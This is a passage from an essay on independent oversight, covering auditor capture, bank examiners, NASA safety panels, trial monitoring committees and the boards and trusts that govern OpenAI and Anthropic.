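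The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors had not expected checks at plants in the ordinary system, but after the engineers checked one of an auditor's plants there, that auditor's reports on such plants became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor on a fixed fee would still want to please plants that might hire him again.

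The regulator also had real power, without which honest reports might have changed little. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

### Moral seduction

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They call their explanation "moral seduction". It applies to auditors who don't realize they are compromised, rather than to those who knowingly do wrong, for example by inventing a pollution reading.

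An accountant's largest client might want to record a sale in December, although the goods won't leave the warehouse until January. The rule is open to argument. The accountant would like to agree, so she reads the client's case for reasons to accept it, though she would have read a stranger's case for reasons to object. She honestly concludes that the treatment is acceptable. The following year the client asks for a little more, and refusing would mean admitting that she had been too lenient before. She never decides to mislead anyone, and the threat of punishment has little effect because she doesn't think she deserves any.

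Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this by having participants value a company while playing roles on one side of a deal. Their valuations favoured their own side. The bias persisted in private judgements, even with a clear incentive to be objective, so the participants seem to have believed their figures. Bazerman also co-wrote the discredited penny-jar paper, but Gino had no part in either of these. The participants had been on their side for only a few minutes. Real auditors have years of contact with a client, which should strengthen the effect, but also professional training, which may weaken it.

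If Moore and colleagues are right, disclosure and stiffer penalties will do little, since both depend on the auditor knowing she is biased. Paying auditors for accuracy may not be enough either. It appeared to work in Gujarat, where much of the false reporting was deliberate, but it did not remove the bias in the laboratory. Random assignment looks more promising for unconscious bias, because an auditor who never had to win the client has less reason to take its side. The Gujarat experiment did not test random assignment separately.

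Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also argue that such conflicts last because accounting firms care about the rules every year and lobby accordingly, while the public takes an interest only briefly after a scandal.

### Changing the auditor

Rotation is the usual remedy for reviewers who get too close to the organizations they review. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to hand over to someone else at least every five years. The rule is meant to bring in a new partner who will question things the old one had come to accept.

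Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found some support for this in a 2014 study of Chinese companies. They used unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts before outsiders see them. Auditors made more corrections in a new partner's first year, as the theory of the fresh look predicts. But they also made more in the departing partner's last year, even before the successor took over. A partner who knows that a successor will soon review the files has good reason to put them in order. Part of the benefit of rotation may therefore come from the expectation of being checked, as with the repeat readings in Gujarat.

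American results are less encouraging. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served the client. A second American study, which CPA Practice Advisor also covers, found some signs that quality fell under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client.

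These studies don't show that long relationships are harmless. Under a five-year limit, the data include no partners who stayed for fifteen years. Changing the partner is also a mild remedy, because the new one belongs to the same firm, depends on the same fee and inherits most of the same team.

Changing the whole firm would be a stronger remedy, but more expensive. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* quotes the US General Accounting Office, which concluded in 2003 that compulsory rotation of firms may not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost of the change and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The false reports continued anyway, because each new firm also had to please the plant that hired it.

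### The examiners inside New York's banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York is one of the twelve regional banks of America's central bank. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it supervised some of the country's biggest banks partly through teams of examiners who worked on the banks' premises all year. The examiners had good access and did not depend on the banks for their pay, but they still failed to see the crisis coming.

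In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Beim had unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. In return, the results were to stay secret.

Beim and his colleagues interviewed the staff and concluded that the main obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners deferred too much to the banks. One employee told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and a drive for consensus weakened their findings.

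If the employee was right about the three weeks, rotation could not have solved the problem, because no supervisor could replace its examiners every fortnight. Three weeks is also too short for close friendships to form. New examiners more likely picked up the habit of deference from their colleagues, much as Ashforth and Anand describe newcomers learning to accept corruption. Any replacements would join the same team and learn the same habit.

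Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts who were willing to speak up, and to encourage them to do so. His own work suggests that a newcomer with full access can see a lot quickly. But his report was secret until the commission investigating the crisis released it, so nobody outside could ask before then whether the New York Fed was following his advice.

The New York Fed hired specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with long experience in bank compliance, who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and they fired her in May 2012, after seven months. Segarra sued, alleging that they had fired her for refusing to change her finding, which the New York Fed denied. The courts dismissed the case because her claim did not fit the whistleblower law she had relied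 on, without deciding whose account was true.

She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica published parts of them in 2014 with the radio programme *This American Life*. In some, the examiners discuss a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander would pay Goldman to hold shares for it temporarily, which helped Santander look better capitalised. The senior examiner called the deal "legal but shady" and arranged to question Goldman about it. After a polite meeting, one of his colleagues worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

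An examiner who gets much of his information through the bank's cooperation has good reason to worry about losing it, so access can reduce his independence even without friendship or money. METR, the AI evaluator, has admitted to a similar pressure when companies redacted its findings. The recordings are limited evidence, since one unhappy employee made them at one bank and journalists chose the extracts. They also show examiners raising the problem, which completely captured examiners would not have done.

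A supervisor can lose knowledge of a bank when it reorganises its staff. In 2012 a trading unit at another bank, JPMorgan Chase, lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that two teams comparing several large banks had recommended a closer examination of the unit, one in 2008 and the other in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried it out. The inspector general blamed weak planning and competing priorities, among other things, and also found that the New York Fed had lost a good deal of knowledge about the unit when it reorganised its supervisors in 2011. Nobody can say whether an examination would have prevented the losses.

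Other changes made supervision depend less on the resident examiners' judgement and the banks' goodwill. From 2010 a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve took a growing role in supervising the largest banks, so the resident team no longer made decisions alone. A law passed that year took away bankers' votes in choosing the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. In 2016 the Federal Reserve made more of its senior examiners wait a year before they could work for a bank they had examined. That November, seven years after Beim's report, the inspector general found that examiners' willingness to share their views still varied between regional Federal Reserve banks, and between teams in the same one, and attributed much of the difference to how individual leaders behaved.

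None of these changes had a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, so it is hard to tell how much they helped. The 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which a different regional Reserve Bank supervised, had more to do with slow action on problems that supervisors had already found. Still, the record is a reason for caution about Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside Anthropic, because he cites these same bank supervisors as his precedent.

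### How much closeness is worth

For a single reviewer, the trade-off can be put in one line:

chance that she reports a problem = chance that she sees it × chance that, having seen it, she recognises it and reports it

Closeness usually raises the first chance and lowers the second. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two combine.

| Reviewer | Sees the problem | Recognises and reports it | Both |
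|---|---|---|---|
| Visits once a year | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Visits every month | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Works there full-time | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Closer contact helps as long as the reviewer's chance of noticing drift grows by a larger factor than her chance of reporting it shrinks. Going from yearly to monthly visits doubles this reviewer's chance of noticing drift and lowers her chance of reporting it by only about a sixth. Moving in full-time then raises her chance of noticing it by 50% but halves her chance of reporting it, so she is less useful than she was when visiting monthly.

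Splitting the work can partly avoid the trade-off that a single reviewer faces. Suppose the full-time reviewer only collects evidence, and a team elsewhere, as detached as the yearly visitor, judges it. If she passes on everything she sees, the chance of a report rises to about 86% (0.9 × 0.95). If she passes on only half of the problems, because the rest no longer seem worth mentioning, the chance falls to 43%, which is worse than the monthly visitor's. The team therefore needs the raw documents as well as her summary, and the right to ask for more.

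Some evidence supports using a second team. The repeat readings in Gujarat seem to have made auditors more careful, and the Chinese audit partners put their work in order before their successors arrived. At JPMorgan, the teams that compared several banks identified the right unit, but they could only recommend an examination, and the people closest to the bank had other priorities.

Having a third party assign and pay reviewers has the strongest support, because only the Gujarat package has been tested in a randomised trial that measured effects on the conduct under review. This arrangement addresses the reviewer's wish to be hired again. Reviewers would still depend on the organisation's goodwill for information, as the bank examiners did, and the effect might not be the same without a regulator behind the review.

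Surprise visits work best when they are short. An engineer who samples a chimney within minutes of arriving measures what the plant was doing before anyone knew she was coming. If the visit is scheduled, the plant's operators can switch on filters or turn down boilers for the day, as Duflo and colleagues note. An inspector who stays in a hospital for a week sees more of it, but most of what she sees happens after staff know she is there.

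Rotation has the weakest evidence of the four. It seems most likely to help when the new reviewer comes from a different team and has no obligations to the organisation under review, and when the old reviewer has to leave usable notes. It could do harm in organisations that take years to understand.

India has since adopted part of the Gujarat design nationwide. The government's August 2025 Environment Audit Rules create a register of professional auditors and provide for assigning them at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The article describes the auditors' independence and the enforcement of the rules as open questions. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* is more critical, arguing that the rules leave gaps in who has authority over what that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

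## Authority to act on a warning

An outside body can see a problem, judge it honestly and still change nothing if nobody has to act on its findings. Many outside bodies have no authority beyond publishing what they find. NASA had years of advice from such bodies before it lost the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

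### Warnings before Columbia

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Its nine members could study NASA's plans and give advice, but not orders.

In 1995 another group of outsiders, led by the space-flight veteran Christopher Kraft, told NASA that the shuttle was mature and reliable. They recommended handing most of its operation to a single contractor, with much less oversight by NASA. The panel called their view of the shuttle complacent and warned that it could lead to serious accidents. NASA took Kraft's advice, which promised to save money. An organisation that has several advisers, and no duty to answer any of them, can pick the advice it prefers. The panel then weakened its own case in November 1996, when it reviewed the new contract and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks (Columbia Accident Investigation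 Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003).

In July 1999 Columbia had two narrow escapes during one launch. A short circuit knocked out a controller on each of two main engines, and a loose pin punctured an engine's cooling tubes, causing a fuel leak. NASA asked Henry McDonald, the director of one of its research centres, to lead a review by experts from NASA, its contractors and the armed forces. One member ran the shuttle's main-engine project, so not all of them were outsiders to the programme. In *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003*, McDonald (2003) recalled that the agency's head told them to "leave no stone unturned".

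The team made more than 90 findings. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) reported that pins had come loose 19 times before without rupturing an engine nozzle, and that these lucky outcomes had led people to accept the risk. For that one flight, the team counted 330 waivers of requirements for critical parts, some dating back to 1988. It warned the programme against accepting a risk solely because earlier flights had succeeded. In about three months, a team made up largely of outsiders had found the same process that Vaughan described in the booster seals, three years before it contributed to another disaster.

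Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000) sorts the recommendations of McDonald's team by deadline, with 4 due before the next flight, 37 within four flights and 30 by January 2001. NASA repaired the wiring across the fleet, strengthened quality inspection at its launch site and proposed a programme of safety upgrades. But it later deferred or dropped nearly all the upgrades, and it never restored its safety organisation to the independent role the team had called for. The team had already noticed NASA's failure to follow through on warnings, remarking that workforce problems reported earlier by the advisory panel remained.

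In March 2002 the panel wrote in its annual report that its concerns had "never been greater", Spaceflight Now reported. The following month its former chair, Richard Blomberg, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. The subcommittee had little political influence. The Los Angeles Times' *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard* describes space policy as a second-tier issue that had slipped further after the attacks of September 2001.

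The testimony was also easy to put aside. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, Blomberg blamed postponed upgrades, ageing equipment and the loss of experienced staff. But he added that safety had not yet suffered, and that he was not worried about the present flight, the next one or perhaps the one after. (Columbia's last launch was the fourth after the hearing.) A manager could agree with all of his testimony without having to make a decision that week.

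None of these reviewers predicted the accident. McDonald's team said it lacked time to examine several systems in depth, including the fuel tank that shed the foam, and Blomberg was mainly worried about age and money. Following the reviewers' advice would therefore not necessarily have saved the crew. But the general warning about past success was right. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. At the review before the next flight, managers repeated their earlier assessments of foam and approved the launch.

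### What the accident board wanted

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had ignored advice from the presidential commission on the Challenger accident for 17 years. The commission had asked for a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA did not change this either. By 2003 the shuttle programme was buying safety services from the centres, so it could decide how much scrutiny to pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters in safety reviews, and therefore had to assess his own work.

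During Columbia's last flight, engineers worried about the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff in the meetings said very little.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, verify that each launch was ready and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A task force had made a similar proposal in 2002, under which NASA, its contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The board had doubts about the details but agreed that the safety body should be able to stop a launch.

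The board's models were two US Navy safety programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Navy programme managers cannot relax a submarine safety requirement without the approval of a separate technical authority. The Navy had also run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had checked, against 14.6% for commercial launches. That comparison is weak evidence, because the rockets and customers differed and the figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing. The Navy programmes' technical authorities are part of the government, and one is part of the Navy itself, so their strength comes more from control over waivers and freedom from the schedule than from being outsiders.

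The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected vigilance to fade again and asked NASA to report to Congress each year on the new authority. All members of the advisory panel resigned in September 2003, after criticism that the panel had been ineffective.

### Autonomy and interdependence

Vaughan (1990) offered an explanation for this weakness well before Columbia. *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* examines why the bodies that regulated safety at NASA missed the flaws behind the Challenger accident, and attributes this to two features of the relationship between an overseer and the organisation it oversees.

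Autonomy means that an overseer and the organisation it oversees are separate, each in control of its own premises, staff and records. This separation protects the overseer's judgement but makes hazards harder to discover, monitor and investigate. The advisory panel could learn about a booster joint only if NASA or the contractor showed it the flight data and its members knew which of thousands of parts to ask about.

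Interdependence means that each side needs something from the other, so a penalty also hurts whoever imposes it. Suppose a county inspector finds that the only local hospital is unsafe. If he closes it, residents have nowhere to go, and its managers know this, so he negotiates, extends deadlines and accepts promises. The NASA panel could not compel anyone, so it relied on Congress to apply pressure. But Congress and NASA depended on each other, which in Vaughan's account blunted the panel's efforts to make NASA comply.

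NASA's internal safety staff had much better access to the information but relied on the agency for their budgets and careers. An outside panel with its own funding would avoid that pressure but still face both of the problems Vaughan describes. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, adds that regulators often succeed in specific cases, although their failures are systematic. That fits what NASA did after 1999, when it repaired the wires its reviewers had identified but did not change the reporting lines.

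The argument implies that giving overseers more power may not solve the problem, because an overseer who would suffer from using a power may never use it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had formal powers that NASA's panel lacked. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

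The Federal Reserve published its own review on 28 April 2023, under Michael Barr, its vice-chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The main steps came late in its growth:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank would cope with withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
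| August 2022 | Downgraded its management and began work on a formal list of commitments for the bank to sign |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how it managed interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the commitments when the bank failed |

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank's growth moved it to a different supervisory team, which took more than a year to issue its first ratings. Supervisors preferred to gather more evidence and reach a consensus before escalating. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Nobody had written that standard down as a policy, so the change looks like drift within the supervisor. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, whose policies the review criticised, disputed this part of the review. Barr was also reviewing his own institution, although he had joined it only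 in July 2022.

At the bank, as at NASA, the burden of proof fell on the people who were worried rather than on those who wanted to carry on. The bank had to respond to each finding with a plan, and supervisors had to check that plan, but the bank continued to operate much as before in the meantime. Managers could work on all 31 open findings without selling the bonds. No finding had a deadline that would trigger automatic action.

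Faster action may not have saved the bank. It had bought most of the bonds before rates rose, so a signed agreement in late 2022 would still have left it with large losses. In earlier examinations, the supervisors had noted weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk, but they underestimated how serious these were. They therefore partly failed to recognise the danger, as well as failing to act on it.

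### Committees that can stop a clinical trial

Medical researchers have a design that deals with some of these problems. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors normally do not know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The people running the trial do not see the results for each group either, because that knowledge could affect how they treat patients. A data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, watches for harm. A statistician separate from the trial's leaders sends the committee the results for each group, and the committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop.

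The committee agrees before the trial how strong the evidence must be. Without such a rule, frequent checking would produce false alarms. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding one by luck. A common solution, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, demands much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced checks, the rule is to consider stopping at check k if

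Z(k) ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k)

Z(k) is the difference between the two groups divided by how much such a difference typically varies by chance. The threshold is 4.56 at the first check, 3.23 at the second and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, applied a version of this rule in its trial of combined hormone pills. It required less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors had widely prescribed the pills to women after menopause, and many expected them to prevent heart disease. The trial enrolled 16,608 women and was due to run for about eight and a half years. In 2000 and 2001 the committee saw more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women on hormones. It had the researchers inform the participants but let the trial continue because the overall balance of harm and benefit was still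 uncertain.

On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the number of breast cancer cases crossed the threshold for harm, with 166 among 8,506 women taking hormones and 124 among 8,102 taking the placebo. A combined measure of risks and benefits also indicated harm. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and its government sponsor ended it in July. Researchers still disagree about how far the results apply to younger women, because the participants were 63 on average.

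The difference in breast cancer was about 4 cases per 1,000 women over five years. A doctor with 50 patients on the pills would have expected about one case in that time, and could not have known whether the pills had caused it. Like the families of Shipman's patients, each doctor saw too little to notice a pattern.

### What carries over to institutions

The committee has little formal power, since it only gives advice and the sponsor decides. It works largely because everyone has agreed beforehand what the evidence will be, who will see it and what question the sponsor must then answer. A sponsor that ignored the advice would struggle to defend itself to patients and regulators if more people were harmed. An organisation could copy most of this by sending its records straight to reviewers without a management summary, fixing the dates of their meetings, and naming the person who has to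 reply to them.

A rule could also set in advance what happens if nobody acts on a warning. In 2003 NASA had 3,233 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had left more than 36% of them unreviewed for ten years. Each waiver stayed in force until someone decided to end it. If waivers had instead expired after two years unless an independent engineer renewed them, NASA would have needed a new decision to keep flying with each fault. A bank supervisor could similarly bar a bank from growing while any serious finding has been open for more than a year.

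Other features of trials don't carry over. A trial has a randomly assigned comparison group, but there is no second NASA without the budget cuts to compare with the real one. Trials also count outcomes such as deaths and cancers, whose meaning rarely changes during the study. Drift has no agreed endpoint, so someone has to choose in advance which changes will count, and an organisation can stay within every chosen limit while drifting in some other way. The choice is even harder for drift toward dominance, though any change that makes the leaders harder to remove could serve as a trigger, whatever the reason for it.

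Stopping a trial is also easier than stopping a bank or a large company. Patients who leave a trial usually return to ordinary care, but a company's customers, staff and investors will resist. Their resistance makes the overseer and the company interdependent again, however carefully the rule is written. OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days.

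For these reasons, a rule for institutions should probably trigger a compulsory decision rather than an automatic shutdown. Trial committees treat their thresholds as guides and also use judgement. The rule should require somebody to decide in writing by a set date, so that the institution does not carry on as before by default.

### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, doubts that more checking generally produces more knowledge. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they increasingly examine its internal control systems. The organisation responds by producing systems and records that are easy to audit. An auditor can then confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure without learning whether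 the hospital treats its patients well.

In Power's view, such an audit mainly produces comfort. Managers and the public feel that someone is in control, and because it is hard to see how good an audit was, the feeling can last until a disaster. People then tend to demand more audits instead of asking why the earlier ones failed. The organisation may satisfy the auditors with a separate office that has little effect on the real work, or the work itself may change to suit the audit, as when teachers spend their time documenting lessons.

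In the 1990s, NASA replaced much of its direct inspection with reviews of the contractor's data and cut the number of compulsory inspection points by more than half. NASA told the Columbia accident board in its first briefings that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that this did not reflect reality. O'Leary and Wegner, with other members of the group that later checked NASA's response to the board's recommendations, wrote that judging the recommendations one at a time might leave an impression of accomplishment, even though they had seen cultural problems persist throughout the work.

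Experiments on Indonesian roads and Gujarat's factories offer the best reply to Power, because they showed that some audits change what they measure. But in both experiments people took physical measurements, by digging up a road or sampling a chimney. Gujarat's earlier audits, many apparently done without real readings, were close to the empty ritual that Power describes. So the experiments show that auditing is not always a ritual, but they also support his suspicion of audits that rely on paperwork.

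A ritual inspection may also do some good, as the drop in deaths during hospital inspection weeks suggests. But the resulting certificate does not show how the hospital performs during the rest of the year.

One way to judge whether an audit is informative or merely comforting is to ask what result would have led the auditor to refuse approval, and how often that has happened. A trial committee can answer the first question before it sees any data. Asking the second would have exposed Gujarat's old auditors, who reported that nearly every plant met the limits for soot and dust.

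## Boards, trusts and advisory councils above AI developers

About ten years ago, technology companies began appointing outsiders to oversee their AI work. The early bodies could only advise, like NASA's safety panel. Some later ones can elect directors, halt the release of a model or overrule the company on individual decisions.

### Three early councils

In 2016 DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, publicly launched a health division to work with British hospitals and appointed a panel of outside reviewers for it. DeepMind chose the members, but they could question staff, commission their own audits and publish a report every year. In June 2018 they gave an early warning of drift toward dominance, saying that the division could gain excessive monopoly power over the hospitals that used its software. They also asked it to clarify its business model and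 its ties to Google's parent company. Five months later Google announced that it would absorb the division. The company probably had ordinary business reasons, but the panel ended because of a reorganisation that the company made for its own convenience.

Google's council on AI ethics lasted nine days. The company announced the council's eight members in late March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council before it met.

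The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave the company a clear warning. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to protect schools. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine members of the board had resigned. Their resignations drew far more attention than their vote had. But advisers can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer critics who know its work.

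### What OpenAI's board had not been told

OpenAI gave its outsiders much more power. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November three outside directors and the company's chief scientist used that power to remove Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

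Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, gave examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one of these incidents. The directors lost confidence in him only after years of such incidents. They had in effect been adding up small differences, as the cumulative-sum test does, but without a written standard or an agreed threshold.

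An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. But a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety cannot know whether it should be concerned. If Toner's account is right, the directors had complete legal authority over the company but less access to information about one of its main decisions than a bank examiner has about a routine loan.

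The directors also published no evidence, so nobody else could check their judgement. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode closely fits Vaughan's account of interdependence, because the board could dismiss Altman but risked losing the staff and having little left to oversee.

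### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said that management would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change but let it go ahead in return for commitments. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake in the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under Delaware's terms, the directors must consider only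 the mission when they decide on safety and security.

Stokel-Walker reports that the agreement with California lets the committee require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is useful against drift because a company can lower its thresholds a little with each model, and a committee that could only enforce them would have to accept the lower standard. Under the agreement, the committee can keep a fixed baseline if it wants.

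Normally, however, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore halt a release only if it notices a problem in what management shows it and chooses to step in. That power may also be of little use when OpenAI keeps a model for its own staff.

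The committee is more independent than it was when Altman was a member. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

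There is no well-known case in which OpenAI's safety committee has halted a release or reported that the company was departing from its own standards. Its most visible work is a 90-day review of safety practices in 2024, which led to recommendations on areas including security and transparency. The committee may have delayed or changed models in private, or it may have done little. Outsiders cannot tell which, because, as Aprill points out, companies like OpenAI have to disclose little about how they are governed.

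The agreements could also change. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 settlement. A dated copy of the present terms would help anyone watching for drift.

### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic put its outsiders in a separate trust, which holds a special share in the company and uses it to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial stake, who would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board. The lawyers who designed the arrangement defended it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a way for corporate governance to help a powerful technology develop safely, and disclosed that they were Anthropic's outside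 counsel.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong. Since then, existing trustees have chosen the new ones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rules in the final prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. A majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee, after first notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

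These rules keep investors from picking the trustees. But a trustee who disagrees with the others can lose her place within a year, and one who gets on with them can stay for twenty years, since there is no equivalent of the UK code's nine-year limit for directors. Nobody outside the group can appoint a trustee the group would not have chosen.

The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the appointees, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by late October.

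For about five months, the board had six members and the trust had elected only three of them, although it had the right to elect a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the company's charter before the listing, says that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could have used that vote in management's favour. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the empty seat. A body whose main power is to appoint directors should not leave one of its four seats empty for that long, even though finding a director for a company about to list on the stock market may take a while.

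### What the trustees see before a release

Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Under the 2024 version of the company's safety policy, its chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether to go ahead with a model that might have dangerous capabilities. Before proceeding, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the company's report on the model and any feedback on that report. The trustees received this evidence in time to object, but Anthropic's staff had written most of it, and the trustees had no veto.

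The company must also tell the trust in advance about certain other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or selling a majority of its shares. loops presumes this is meant to let the trust act through its directors. The requirement gives the trust warning of sudden, large events, but it would not help with gradual change, because no single step would be big enough to require notice.

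It is also unclear whether the directors must approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board. Directors can still replace a chief executive whose decisions they dislike, but that is a drastic way to object to one model, and it may fail, as it did for OpenAI's directors.

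Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The trust appointed both. Neither is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what an unusual test result means. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors do badly where information is hard to obtain, and this applies especially to such a company. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could help the committee if they are allowed to report to it directly.

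### The founders' special share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its plan to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) called the company's structure "novel" and described five classes of stock. One, Class F, consists of a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. The holder is a company owned by seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

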